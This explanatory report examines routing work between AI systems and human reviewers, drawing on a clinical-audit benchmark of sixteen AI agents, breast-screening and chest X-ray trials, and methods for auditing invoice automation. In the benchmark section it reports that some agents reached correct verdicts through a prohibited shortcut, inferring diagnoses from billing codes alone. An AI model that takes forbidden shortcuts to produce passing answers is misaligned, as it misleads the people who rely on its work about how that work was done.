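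Assuming that a_h stays constant is still useful if a company knows whether the resulting forecast is too high or too low. Suppose the company has measured a_h under its present rule, and its reviewers do better on cases with higher scores and would handle each case as before. The forecast is then too high for more automation and too low for more review. If the forecast for more automation misses the target, the actual rate would miss it too. If the forecast meets the target, the company still needs to find out how its reviewers do on the cases that would remain under review.

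## A clinical-audit test of sixteen AI agents

In September 2026, Chatrath and colleagues, a team from Scale AI and two universities, tested sixteen AI agents on questions about hospital records. They measured coverage and accepted-case success but assumed a constant review success rate of 90%. No clinician reviewed the cases that the routing rule sent to people.

### The audit questions

The questions come from *CliniCARE-Bench*, a benchmark that much of the same team had built. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians on 25 kinds of audit question and applied each to 30 patients in MIMIC-IV, a large collection of anonymized records from one American hospital. For example, one question is whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent has to establish the patient's normal level of creatinine (a waste product that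 builds up when the kidneys fail), find the time of the scan, and check whether any reading in the next 48 hours exceeded a published limit.

The agent answers yes, no, or one of two "indeterminate" verdicts. "Lack of data" means the record lacks the necessary data, and "medically ambiguous" means the data are there but don't support a single medical interpretation. An indeterminate verdict counts as a success if it matches the reference verdict, and an agent can give one with full confidence, so it differs from a decision to send the case to a person. Of the 750 reference verdicts, 352 are yes, 248 are no, 123 are "lack of data" and 27 are "medically ambiguous".

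In the deployment study, Chatrath and colleagues call this mix the natural distribution. But they built the benchmark by deliberately sampling likely yes, no and indeterminate cases, and they warned that the resulting mix does not show how common each outcome is. A hospital's own audits would probably have a different mix, so the same threshold would give a different coverage and overall success rate.

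### Stated confidence as the routing score

Each agent ended its report with a confidence from 0% to 100%, which Chatrath and colleagues used as the routing score. These scores were badly misleading in one benchmark case. A patient with cirrhosis had fluid in the abdomen, but nobody had sampled it, so the record could neither confirm nor rule out an infection there, and the right verdict was "lack of data". Thirteen of the sixteen agents answered yes or no, with confidences between 78% and 100%. The three that gave the right verdict stated 0%, 50% and 95%. A threshold of 80% would have accepted twelve wrong verdicts and sent two of the three right ones to a clinician.

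Chatrath and colleagues picked this case to illustrate failures, and confidence was more informative on average. To choose a threshold for each agent, they split the 750 cases at random into two halves of 375. On the first half, they looked for the highest coverage at which the estimated overall success rate was at least five points above the target, or 81% for a target of 76%. They then applied the same threshold to the second half. An agent passed if the 95% lower confidence bound on its overall success rate was at least 76%, with review success still assumed to be 90%.

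The five-point margin guards against thresholds that did well on the first half by luck. Chatrath and colleagues repeated the procedure for 31 targets, and 95% of the resulting thresholds passed on the second half. Without the margin, only 46% did.

### GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5

The main comparison is between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. On the first half of the cases, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. But GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of its cases to meet the 76% target, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6% reviewed.

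Chatrath and colleagues attribute this to Sonnet 5's confidence, which better separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. The AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, is 0.681 for Sonnet 5 and 0.601 for GPT-5.4. More of Sonnet 5's errors are therefore among its least confident verdicts, and the rule can catch them with fewer reviews. Both figures are modest compared with the 0.91 reached by the fused score that Jin and colleagues built for invoices. The sixteen agents here range from 0.563 to 0.711.

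The table gives the results in more detail. The counts of accepted verdicts follow from the published rates.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right without review, first half | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| AUROC, first half | 0.601 | 0.681 |
| Review share, second half | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Accepted verdicts that were right, second half | 178 of 228 (78%) | 221 of 264 (84%) |
| Overall success rate if review success is 90% | 82.8% | 85.6% |
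| Lower bound on that rate | 79.7% | 82.6% |

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Chatrath and colleagues chose this pair from 120 possible ones because the two agents had similar accuracy and different routing quality on the first half, and picking a pair for its large gap tends to exaggerate the gap. Each AUROC also has a standard error of about 0.03 by a standard approximation, so a gap of 0.08 is a little under two standard errors of the difference if the two estimates are independent.

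Second, the two agents are tied only on the first half of the cases. The published results imply that on the second half GPT-5.4 was right on 69.3% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 75.2%. This difference helps Sonnet 5 in the last three rows of the table but doesn't affect the thresholds, which came from the first half. Sonnet 5's confidence still appears to be the better guide on the second half, where its accepted verdicts were right about 29 percentage points more often than its routed ones, compared with 22 points for GPT-5.4.

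Across all sixteen agents, accuracy and AUROC had a correlation of −0.12. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC but one of the lowest accuracies. Sixteen agents, several of them from the same families, are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but a company can't infer from an agent's place on a leaderboard how well its confidence will route cases.

### Break-even review success

Nobody measured review success, so we calculate an agent's break-even review success, which is the lowest value at which the whole system still meets the target. We subtract the accepted cases' contribution to the lower bound from the target, then divide the result by the review share.

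For Sonnet 5, the lower bound is 0.826, and reviewed cases contribute 0.296 × 0.9, or about 0.266. That leaves 0.560 from accepted cases. The reviewers must supply the remaining 0.76 − 0.560 = 0.200 from 29.6% of the cases, so

break-even review success = 0.200 / 0.296 ≈ 0.68

The same calculation gives 0.805 for GPT-5.4. If clinicians are right on 90% of audits overall but only 75% of the routed ones, the lower bound is about 78% for Sonnet 5, which still passes, and about 74% for GPT-5.4, which fails. Sonnet 5 would still pass if clinicians' accuracy on routed audits were 22 points lower than assumed, while GPT-5.4 would fail if it were 10 points lower.

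On the second half, both agents were right on about 55% of the cases that their thresholds sent to review. A clinician who kept 98% of those right verdicts would have to correct about 80% of the wrong ones to reach the assumed 90%. To reach the break-even rate, she would have to correct about 31% of Sonnet 5's wrong verdicts or 58% of GPT-5.4's. Correcting 31% seems easy for someone who knows the medicine. It is less clear that she could correct 58%, since finding an error may mean searching a long record again.

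Chatrath and colleagues treat the lower bound slightly inconsistently. In describing their method, they say it should allow for chance variation in the review share, because 27% or 32% of cases might go to review in another sample of 375 patients. In the appendix, they hold the share at its observed value and attach uncertainty only to accepted-case success, a. The omitted variation would add c·(1 − c)·(a − a_h)² to the variance per case, which is otherwise c·a·(1 − a), where c is coverage and a_h is the assumed review success. For Sonnet 5, this adds about 0.001 to a variance of 0.096. The addition is small because a is close to a_h, and by a normal approximation it would not change any of the sixteen results at the 76% target.

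### An agent that fails even with perfect reviewers

GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, has the lowest review share of the sixteen, at 10.9%. Its estimated overall success rate is 76.2%, just above the target, but it fails because the lower bound is only 72.5%. It would fail even with perfect reviewers, who would add only about one point to the lower bound because they see only about one case in nine.

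Chatrath and colleagues attribute GLM-5.2's failure to the uncertainty that comes with accepting so many cases. An unlucky split probably contributed too. The model was right on 75.7% of the first half and only 71.5% of the second, and its estimated overall success rate dropped from at least 81% to 76.2%. It would have passed with a margin of 7.5 points instead of five, but people would have reviewed 32.0% of its cases, compared with 22.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 21.3% for GPT-5.5, which both matched its accuracy on the first half.

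GLM-5.2 fails "at any review success" only at this threshold. When Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers were right 80% of the time, the procedure chose a stricter threshold that sent 37.6% of cases to review, and GLM-5.2 passed. GPT-5.6 Luna passed with review success at 80%, failed at 85% and passed again at 90%. Assuming worse reviewers makes the procedure stricter about what it accepts, and on new cases this sometimes helps more than better reviewers would.

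### Too few confidence values

A threshold can't separate cases with the same score, so it must accept all of them or none. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values on the first half, and the Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases. At the 76% target, no threshold for Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 81% on the first half unless people reviewed every case. It therefore passes only with full review, and its overall success rate is exactly 90% because that is the assumed success rate of review.

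Its next threshold down would have sent 33.6% of cases to review. On the second half, that threshold gave a lower bound of 80.8%, well above the target. A company couldn't have known this in advance, and choosing the threshold after seeing the second half would defeat the purpose of the test. But the jump from 33.6% to 100% shows how much extra review a coarse score can cause.

The same problem can make a model with a higher AUROC need more review. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were each right on 66.4% of the first half, and Qwen had the higher AUROC, at 0.711 against 0.676. Yet Qwen needed review on 61.9% of cases and MiniMax on 33.9%. Qwen's nearest usable threshold gave an overall success rate of 87.4%, when the target was only 76%. The number of cases that share the confidence values near the threshold a company needs matters more than the number of different values, which was similar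 for the two models on the second half, at 18 for Qwen and 19 for MiniMax.

Charusaie and Samadi's result supports choosing at random among tied cases, which would remove most of this difference. Qwen's overall success rate was 77.5% with 22.7% review at one threshold, and 87.4% with 61.9% review at a stricter one. Applying the stricter threshold to a random third or so of cases would let Qwen match MiniMax's 80.9% with about 36% review. A similar mixture would have let Gemini 3.1 Pro meet the 81% requirement on the first half with no more than about 57% review. Chatrath and colleagues didn't test such rules, so their review shares depend partly on how agents round their confidence.

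### Other values of review success

Chatrath and colleagues also reran the whole procedure with other assumed values of review success. The last column averages over all sixteen agents and 31 targets.

| Assumed review success | GPT-5.4 review share at 76% | Sonnet 5 review share at 76% | Difference | Average review share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% | 27.2 points | 76.3% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% | 20.3 points | 65.1% |
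| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% | 9.6 points | 53.0% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% | 3.7 points | 44.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% | 1.6 points | 38.9% |

The difference between the two agents nearly disappears if reviewers are perfect and almost triples if they are right 80% of the time. Good reviewers can make up for a poor routing score, because even a badly chosen case gains a lot from review. Sonnet 5 needs less review at every level of reviewer accuracy, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure, but its size depends mostly on reviewer accuracy, which nobody measured. At 80% accuracy, nine of the sixteen agents need people to review every case.

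*Introducing READY* presents the 90% ceiling on the overall success rate as a finding that reliability "tops out at the human reviewer's own accuracy". The ceiling applies here only because the success rate on accepted cases stayed below 90% at every coverage level observed.

They also report that every agent needs full review once the target reaches about 85%. This largely results from the five-point margin, since a target of 85% requires 90% on the first half, which is the ceiling. With 41.6% of cases reviewed, Sonnet 5's lower bound on the second half was 85.6%, so reviewing fewer than half of the cases may well be enough to meet a target of 85%.

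A stricter definition of success also raises the review share. Some agents reached the right verdict by a prohibited shortcut, such as inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those verdicts as failures, the average review share rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. The share was 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 41.6% for Sonnet 5. In the appendix text they call both agents "undeployable" under this definition, but their table shows both passing. They kept review success at 90%, although clinicians would now also have to avoid the shortcuts.

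### How plausible is 90%?

The best available evidence on clinicians comes from how the benchmark was built. Chatrath and colleagues took most reference verdicts from a majority vote of three AI agents that had the full scoring criteria. The agents agreed on 556 cases, split two to one on 183, and gave three different answers on 11, which went to clinicians. Two of the three models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also among the sixteen tested, which may slightly inflate their scores.

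To check the vote, clinicians gave their own verdicts on 75 cases. On the 70 where the vote had produced a majority, they matched the reference 64 times, or 91%. That is close to the assumed 90%, but the sample covers all kinds of cases, whereas a routing rule sends people the cases where an agent is uncertain. Clinicians matched the reference in all 46 cases where the three agents had been unanimous, and in 18 of the 24 (75%) where the agents had split.

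Two clinicians also judged the same 25 cases independently and agreed on 80% of them. As with the essay raters, this limits their average accuracy, in this case to at most 90%. The assumed value is therefore the highest average these clinicians could have achieved on a mixed sample. Chatrath and colleagues found that the clinicians agreed less often on cases where the agents had split.

If low confidence tends to coincide with splits between agents, as seems likely, review success on routed cases is probably below 90%. Sonnet 5 would still exceed its break-even rate of 68% even if every routed case were a split one and clinicians matched the reference on 75% of them. GPT-5.4 would fall below its break-even rate of 80.5% if splits made up more than about 78% of its routed cases. But the 75% comes from only 24 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 90%, so even Sonnet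 5 might not break even.

These clinicians also worked under different conditions from a reviewer in a running system. Each read reports from three agents and never searched the patient's record. A reviewer who receives one agent's doubtful report has less to compare it with, though she could open the record. Reviewers may also differ in skill, and Lonkar mentions this as a limitation of his model, which uses a single error rate for reviewed cases.

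The assumption of 90% review success is most problematic when it is used to compare routing rules. Chatrath and colleagues tried a second rule that sends every indeterminate verdict to a clinician and applies the confidence threshold only to yes and no verdicts. The average review share fell from 53.0% to 48.9%, although they had expected the rule to waste reviews. It fell because agents' indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for yes and no. But they assumed 90% review success under both rules, and the second rule gives clinicians more of the records that agents found incomplete or ambiguous. Clinicians may find many of those hard to settle too. If their success on those cases is much below 90%, the apparent reduction in reviews could disappear.

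## Medical screening: simulations with fixed readings and trials with live readers

Medical screening offers better evidence about human review than the clinical-audit test, because screening programmes keep the images and the doctors' decisions, and later tests often show who had the disease. Researchers have used these records to simulate routing rules, and a few have also tested such rules in live trials.

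A retrospective simulation applies a routing rule to old images. Researchers use the machine's output for images the rule accepts and the doctor's original reading for images it routes to a person. This captures the composition effect, because each routed case has its own reading. It leaves out the behaviour effect, because the original readings can't change in response to the rule. The design therefore assumes case-level stability. In a prospective trial, doctors work under the new rule, so the result includes both effects.

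Simulations sometimes lack recorded readings of the images a rule would use, and substitute readings of other images. *Workload reduction of digital breast tomosynthesis screening using artificial intelligence* (2025) simulates a rule under which radiologists would look only at a flat image computed from a three-dimensional scan if a woman's risk is low. The trial that supplied the data had no readings of these computed images, so the simulation uses readings of the same women's ordinary mammograms.

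### Retinal photographs

Raghu and colleagues simulated routing for diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina. The task was to decide whether a photograph of the back of the eye showed disease serious enough to refer to a specialist. Several doctors graded each test photograph separately, then a group discussed it and agreed on a grade. The researchers treated this grade as correct. Individual doctors were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs, a neural network on about 4%, and the best mixture of the two on about 3.5%.

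Because several doctors had graded each photograph, Raghu and colleagues could estimate the chance of human error for each one. If two of eight doctors gave a grade different from the agreed one, for example, the estimated chance was 25%. Doctors had a lower chance of error than the network on only about 5% of the photographs, but dividing the photographs between doctors and the network could still outperform full automation.

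A working system has to estimate these chances, so Raghu and colleagues trained one small network to predict when the main network would be wrong and another to predict when doctors would disagree with each other. Disagreement is an imperfect guide to error, since a photograph that misleads every doctor in the same way produces no disagreement. Sorting photographs by the true difference in error gave much larger gains, but that requires knowing the right answers. The main network's own uncertainty, which is available without extra work, was enough to beat both the doctors and full automation.

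Part of the gain came from extra grading by doctors rather than from routing. When the network handles half of the photographs, the simulation gives each remaining photograph two doctors' grades instead of one. Review success therefore changes both because the cases are different and because more doctors grade each one.

The simulation refers a patient only if more than half of the grades favour referral, so with two grades both doctors have to agree. Compared with one doctor, this makes needless referrals rarer but missed disease more common, a shift that the error rate does not show.

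The 3.5% is probably a little optimistic, because Raghu and colleagues tried different shares of automation on the same photographs they used to report the result. The network made no errors on the 44% of photographs that their method ranked as safest to automate. The error-free share was smaller in a second collection, where the reference grades were less reliable. One of three trained versions of the system made two errors in the tenth of those photographs ranked safest.

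### Breast screening with recorded readings

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated a rule with two thresholds. The rule clears a mammogram as normal if its score is below the lower threshold, flags it as suspicious if its score is above the upper one, and otherwise uses the radiologist's original reading. They tested the rule on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two German screening sites that had supplied no training data, and weighted the results to match the real share of cancers.

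Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, built CoDoC, a system that works with an existing diagnostic AI. It uses past cases to estimate how often clinicians and the AI are right at each AI score, separately for people with and without the disease. It then defers to clinicians at the scores where they do better, after weighing missed disease against false alarms. The training set for the British version contained only 243 cancers, so CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores. The study uses recorded readings both to set the deferral rule and to measure its success, so both steps would be affected if clinicians would not read a given case the same way again.

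The British test covered 25,856 women, of whom 414 had biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom the system or reader flags, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the system or reader clears.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Exams with no human reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leibig and colleagues** | | | |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% | None |
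| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | All |
| Two-threshold rule | 89.8% | 94.3% | At least 63% |
| **Dvijotham and colleagues** | | | |
| First reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | None |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | All |
| CoDoC, tuned for specificity | 64.4% | 96.5% | 85% |
| CoDoC, tuned for sensitivity | 72.6% | 91.8% | 66% |

In the German study, Leibig and colleagues counted only cancers that screening had found, so two readers together have a sensitivity of 100% by definition. In the British study, Dvijotham and colleagues also counted cancers found over the following three years, many of which no reader had noticed. The German radiologists were therefore not necessarily better than the British ones, and we can't tell from the German figures whether the machine would have cleared or caught the cancers that both radiologists missed.

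British screening normally uses two readers, with a third opinion if necessary. Compared with that procedure, CoDoC raised specificity from 96.1% to 96.9% at about the same sensitivity and cut human reading by two-thirds. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, but for two of them, they found that no deferral rule based on the score could have achieved a significant improvement.

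Leibig and colleagues state that their simulation does not account for how radiologists respond to the AI. In practice, they would have radiologists read the suspicious exams too, and the software would give a warning only if a radiologist called one of them normal. With 63% of the exams cleared, cancers would be more than twice as common among the rest as in the usual mix that radiologists saw when they made the recorded readings.

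A simulation can also misjudge the share of cases sent for review, even if readers don't change their behaviour. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's system had a sensitivity of 54.1% on 115,973 old British mammograms, compared with 43.7% for the first reader. Researchers then ran the system alongside normal care at 12 sites, without letting it influence decisions. The new data differed enough from the old that the threshold needed recalibration. A hospital that kept the old threshold could have sent a different share of exams for review than it had planned.

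### A trial in which software cleared mammograms unread

The AITIC trial at a screening unit in Córdoba, Spain, tested automatic acceptance. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial applied two strategies to every exam from 31,301 women. In the standard strategy, two radiologists read each exam without AI. In the other, software scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10 and cleared those that scored 7 or lower, and two radiologists read the rest with the software's support. The software cleared 19,917 exams, or 63.6%.

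Before the trial, Raya-Povedano and colleagues simulated autonomous triage on 15,987 older exams, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce mammography, DBT workload for radiologists*. The trial's entry in a public register, MedPath's *Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs in Córdoba*, predicted that the new strategy would cut the workload by more than half. Researchers can forecast the workload reduction from the scores and the threshold alone, but to forecast how many cancers will be found or how many women will be recalled for further tests, they also need to know how readers will behave.

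The paired design lets us calculate what fixed readings would have predicted. The two strategies together found 252 cancers, including 24 found only under the standard strategy and 54 found only under the AI strategy. The software had cleared 11 of those 24. If the radiologists had read the other exams exactly as they did without AI, the AI strategy would have found 187 cancers, 11 fewer than the 198 found under the standard strategy. It would also have recalled fewer women, since clearing exams can only remove recalls. The recall counts below are calculated from the published cancer counts and the share of recalled women who had cancer.

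| | Standard strategy | AI strategy with fixed readings | AI strategy in the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams read by radiologists | 31,301 | 11,384 | 11,384 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 187 | 228 |
| Women recalled | about 1,501 | at most 1,490 | about 1,723 |

A forecast from fixed readings would therefore have been 41 cancers too low and missed at least 230 recalls. The share of women recalled rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which failed the trial's non-inferiority test because the test allowed a relative increase of only 5%.

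Chance differences between readings can't easily explain this. On the routed exams, radiologists with AI support found 54 cancers that the unaided readers had missed, and missed 13 that the unaided readers had found. If both groups had worked in the same way, these two numbers should have been about equal.

The mix of cases can't explain it either, because both strategies covered the same routed exams. This lets the trial separate case mix from reading behaviour unusually well, but it does not show why the readings changed. The radiologists had the software's support, and known cancers made up 2.1% of the exams routed to them, compared with 0.8% of all exams. Either the support or the higher prevalence could make a reader more willing to recall a woman, and laboratory work suggests that higher prevalence could do so even without AI support.

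The trial would have needed a third strategy, in which radiologists read every exam with the same support, to isolate the effect of routing. *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading* (Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues, 2023) studied AI support for double reading at the same unit, but in women screened during the year before the trial.

The results also differed by image type. On ordinary mammograms, the AI strategy found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women and had a recall rate 1.3 percentage points higher. On tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image from X-rays taken at several angles, detection and recall hardly changed, even though nine of the 11 cancers that the software cleared were in tomosynthesis exams. The supported radiologists must have found enough additional cancers in the tomosynthesis exams they read to offset these misses.

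### What overall accuracy hides when disease is rare

The overall success rate R is misleading for this trial. If each missed known cancer and each false recall counts as one error, the standard strategy had 54 missed cancers and 1,303 false recalls, for an R of 95.7%. The AI strategy had 24 missed cancers and 1,495 false recalls, for an R of 95.1%. The standard strategy therefore had the higher R, although it found 30 fewer cancers. Clearing every woman without reading any images would have missed all 252 cancers and still given an R of 99.2%.

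Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem because they treat women with and without cancer separately. Each splits by path in the same way as R. Let u be the share of women with cancer whose exams the system accepts without review, and v the same share among women without cancer. Then

sensitivity = u · (sensitivity on accepted exams) + (1 − u) · (sensitivity on reviewed exams)

specificity = v · (specificity on accepted exams) + (1 − v) · (specificity on reviewed exams)

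If π is the share of women with cancer, then R = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity. When π is 0.8%, R is almost equal to specificity.

In the AITIC trial, the software could accept an exam only by calling it normal. Sensitivity on accepted exams was therefore zero, since every cancer among them went undetected, and specificity was 100%. Here is the AI strategy by path:

| | Exams | Known cancers | Sensitivity | Specificity | Success rate |
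|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the software | 19,917 | 11 | 0% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Read by two radiologists | 11,384 | 241 | 94.6% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| All | 31,301 | 252 | 90.5% | 95.2% | 95.1% |

The 99.9% success rate on cleared exams in the first row is a poor measure of missed cancers. It would still have been about 99.7% if the software had cleared 50 of the 252 cancers, a fifth of the total. The share of cancers that the software cleared, u, is more informative. It was 11 out of 252, or 4.4%.

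All these figures leave out cancers that both strategies missed. Screening programmes usually discover such cancers when a woman develops symptoms before her next appointment, but OncoDaily notes that the paired design could not assess these interval cancers separately for each strategy. A woman could be treated if either strategy found her cancer, so nobody can observe what would have happened under the other strategy alone.

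The split also matters when a programme chooses its threshold. In the German simulation, a less cautious threshold for clearing exams raised the share correctly cleared from 63.0% to 73.8%. Sensitivity fell from 89.8% to 88.3%, and specificity rose from 94.3% to 95.2%. If 600 of every 100,000 women screened have cancer, the change would result in nine more missed cancers and about 900 fewer false alarms per 100,000 women, so R would rise by 0.9 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed cancer is than a false alarm.

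### The MASAI trial

In MASAI, the largest randomized trial in this area, researchers in Sweden assigned 105,915 women either to standard double reading or to a strategy in which AI sent low-risk exams to one radiologist and high-risk exams to two. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the first author, Jessie Gommers, stresses that at least one radiologist still has to read each exam. The trial did not test automatic acceptance, so coverage was zero, and AI determined only whether one or two radiologists read each exam.

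Reading work fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers without an increase in false positives, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. A simulation with fixed readings would not have predicted the additional cancers, because it assumes that radiologists read each exam as before. Under that assumption, removing the second reader from low-risk exams should leave detection unchanged or lower it.

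MASAI also measured interval cancers, which AITIC could not. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, the result makes it less likely that the extra detections came with more missed cancers elsewhere.

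The women were randomly assigned, so differences between the two groups of women are unlikely to explain the result. Randomization does not separate the effect of routing from the effect of AI support, because the AI group received both. Researchers would also need AI scores for the control group's images to compare how radiologists in each group read low-risk and high-risk exams.

### Chest X-rays

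Studies of automatic clearing of chest X-rays are much larger but provide less evidence about human readers. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective. They reconstructed the numbers of correct and incorrect results for most of the studies from published rates. The table covers the two prospective studies, from Moscow and Singapore, and the two largest retrospective ones.

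| Study | Images cleared by AI | Cleared images that were normal | Abnormal images that the AI cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moscow, 575,549 images | 54.8% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| Singapore, 20,944 images | 28.6% | 95.0% | 2.4% |
| United Arab Emirates, 1,309,443 images | 71.5% | 99.9% | 3.8% |
| India, 1,012,851 images | 99.8% | 99.9% | 33.3% |

Accepted-case success was 99.9% in three of the studies, although the AI cleared one in a thousand of the abnormal images in Moscow and one in three in India. The Singapore system had the lowest accepted-case success, but it cleared a smaller share of the abnormal images than the Emirates system. About 61% of the Singapore images were abnormal, compared with 1.5% in the Emirates, so a cleared image was more likely to be abnormal in Singapore. Ranking these two systems by accepted-case success alone would mislead anyone mainly worried about missed disease.

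The Moscow study may understate the share of abnormal images that the AI cleared by mistake. Its figures imply that 45% of the images were abnormal, whereas Vasilev and colleagues say that 1% to 20% of chest X-rays usually are. The figures also imply that all 260,058 images the AI did not clear were abnormal, which would mean it raised no false alarms. The study probably checked the cleared images for errors and counted all the others as abnormal. If only 10% of the images were really abnormal, the AI cleared 290 of those, or 0.5%. If only 1% were, the same 290 would be about 5% of the abnormal images.

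Vasilev, who also led the Moscow study, concludes with his colleagues that such systems are ready for clinical practice. Their evidence is mostly about the AI's performance. The published counts don't include how well the radiologists read the images the AI left to them, so they can't be used to calculate R or to tell whether reading behaviour changed.

British hospitals can't yet supply that evidence through routine use because current rules require a human to sign off each report, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) by Nash, Vaz and colleagues. They also worry that radiologists who rarely saw a normal image would find the work more tiring and might lose some confidence in calling an image normal. Systems with a sensitivity above 99% have had specificities of only 28% to 67%, so many normal images would still reach radiologists,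 flagged as possibly abnormal. Nash and colleagues did not measure how any of this would affect radiologists.

One remedy they suggest is to mix some of the cleared images back into radiologists' work at random. This could use up much of the labour that automation saves. In Córdoba, lowering the share of known cancers among routed exams from 2.1% to 1.5% would have required returning about 4,700 exams, nearly a quarter of those the software had cleared.

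## Measuring the two success rates in a running system

The screening trials could count errors because biopsies and later tests showed who had cancer. Most offices that run a selectively automated system have no comparable check. At the invoice desk, the logs give the exact coverage c and record every routing score, software reading and clerk's decision. They don't show whether the accepted readings were right or what the clerks would have done with those invoices, and often don't show whether the clerks' own decisions were right.

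Complaints are a poor measure of accepted-case success because some errors go unreported. Suppose 35 of the 700 accepted amounts are wrong, 15 too low and 20 too high. Suppliers usually report underpayments but often don't report overpayments. If the company hears about 12 of the underpayments and two of the overpayments, it will count 14 errors and put accepted-case success at 98% instead of 95%.

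### The selective-labels problem

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named a general form of this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. A court learns whether a defendant would return only if the judge grants bail. The released defendants are not a random sample, and the judge may have relied on things that no dataset records, such as behaviour in the courtroom.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem at a company that made small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when loan officers had approved an application that the model would have refused. There were no such records when the officers had refused an application that the model would have approved, because no loan was made.

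*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2024) analyzes randomized trials of AI advice. D'Amour explains that if chance decides which applications an officer handles with AI advice, the difference in error rates between decisions made with and without advice can be calculated exactly, even though nobody sees whether refused applicants would have defaulted. Random assignment makes the share of would-be defaulters the same in both groups, so this unknown share cancels when one error rate is subtracted from the other. The calculation assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on the decision about that applicant, not on how the officer reached it or on decisions about other applicants.

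The error rate of a model acting alone can only be bounded. If officers refuse 300 of 1,000 applications and the model would approve 100 of those, nobody knows how those 100 would have turned out, so the model could make anywhere from 100 more errors than the officers to 100 fewer.

Unlike a refused loan, an invoice has a right amount whether the system accepted it or sent it to a clerk. Somebody can find that amount by checking the order and the delivery note or by phoning the supplier. An audit can therefore establish the right amounts for accepted invoices, but finding out what a clerk would have done with them requires a clerk to handle some of them.

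*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives two conditions under which selectively observed results still allow an exact estimate. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a result is observed must be unrelated to the result itself, and every kind of case must have some chance of being observed. A rule that routes by score alone meets the first condition, because nothing else affects who reviews the invoice, but fails the second, because an invoice above the threshold never reaches a clerk.

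If staff may also pull out invoices that look odd to them, the first condition fails too. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such unrecorded reasons leads to misleading evaluations. The company should at least log these invoices separately.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy, contraction, uses differences between decision-makers. It starts with the most lenient judge, whose cases have the most known outcomes, and lets the algorithm detain more of that judge's released defendants until it is as strict as another judge. Their failure rates can then be compared. A company with several offices could do something similar with the office that routes the most invoices, which has human results for the widest range of scores. To estimate review success under a rule that routes fewer invoices, the company would drop the records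 of those the rule would not route. This works only if the offices receive similar invoices and the clerks would handle each invoice the same way when fewer are routed.

### Why agreement does not measure success

Companies often track how often reviewers agree with the software, since the logs contain both answers. Suppose the software read 120 of 300 routed invoices correctly. A clerk keeps 98% of the correct readings, repairs 70% of the wrong ones and leaves the other wrong ones unchanged. She then agrees with the software on 57% of the invoices, although the software was right on 40% and the final amounts are right on 81%.

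Suppose she becomes careless and repairs only 35% of the wrong readings. Agreement rises to 78%, while review success falls to 60%. A clerk who approved everything would have 100% agreement and 40% review success.

Confirming a correct reading and accepting a wrong one look the same in the log, although Lonkar counts them as different outcomes of review. To tell them apart, the company needs the true amount from another source.

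### Auditing both streams

To measure accepted-case success, the company draws a random sample of accepted invoices and has an auditor determine the right amount for each. The auditor should work from the order and the delivery note where possible, without seeing the software's reading, which could anchor her judgment. She also shouldn't know that the system accepted the invoice. If she did, she would expect few errors, and research on rare targets suggests she would then miss more of them.

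Mixing accepted and reviewed invoices in one audit pile keeps the auditor from knowing which ones a clerk has reviewed. It also gives the company the second measurement it needs, an independent judgment of the reviewed invoices. The auditor shouldn't see the clerk's answers either. Even when the auditor and clerk agree, they may have made the same mistake, so the company should check some of the agreed amounts with the supplier.

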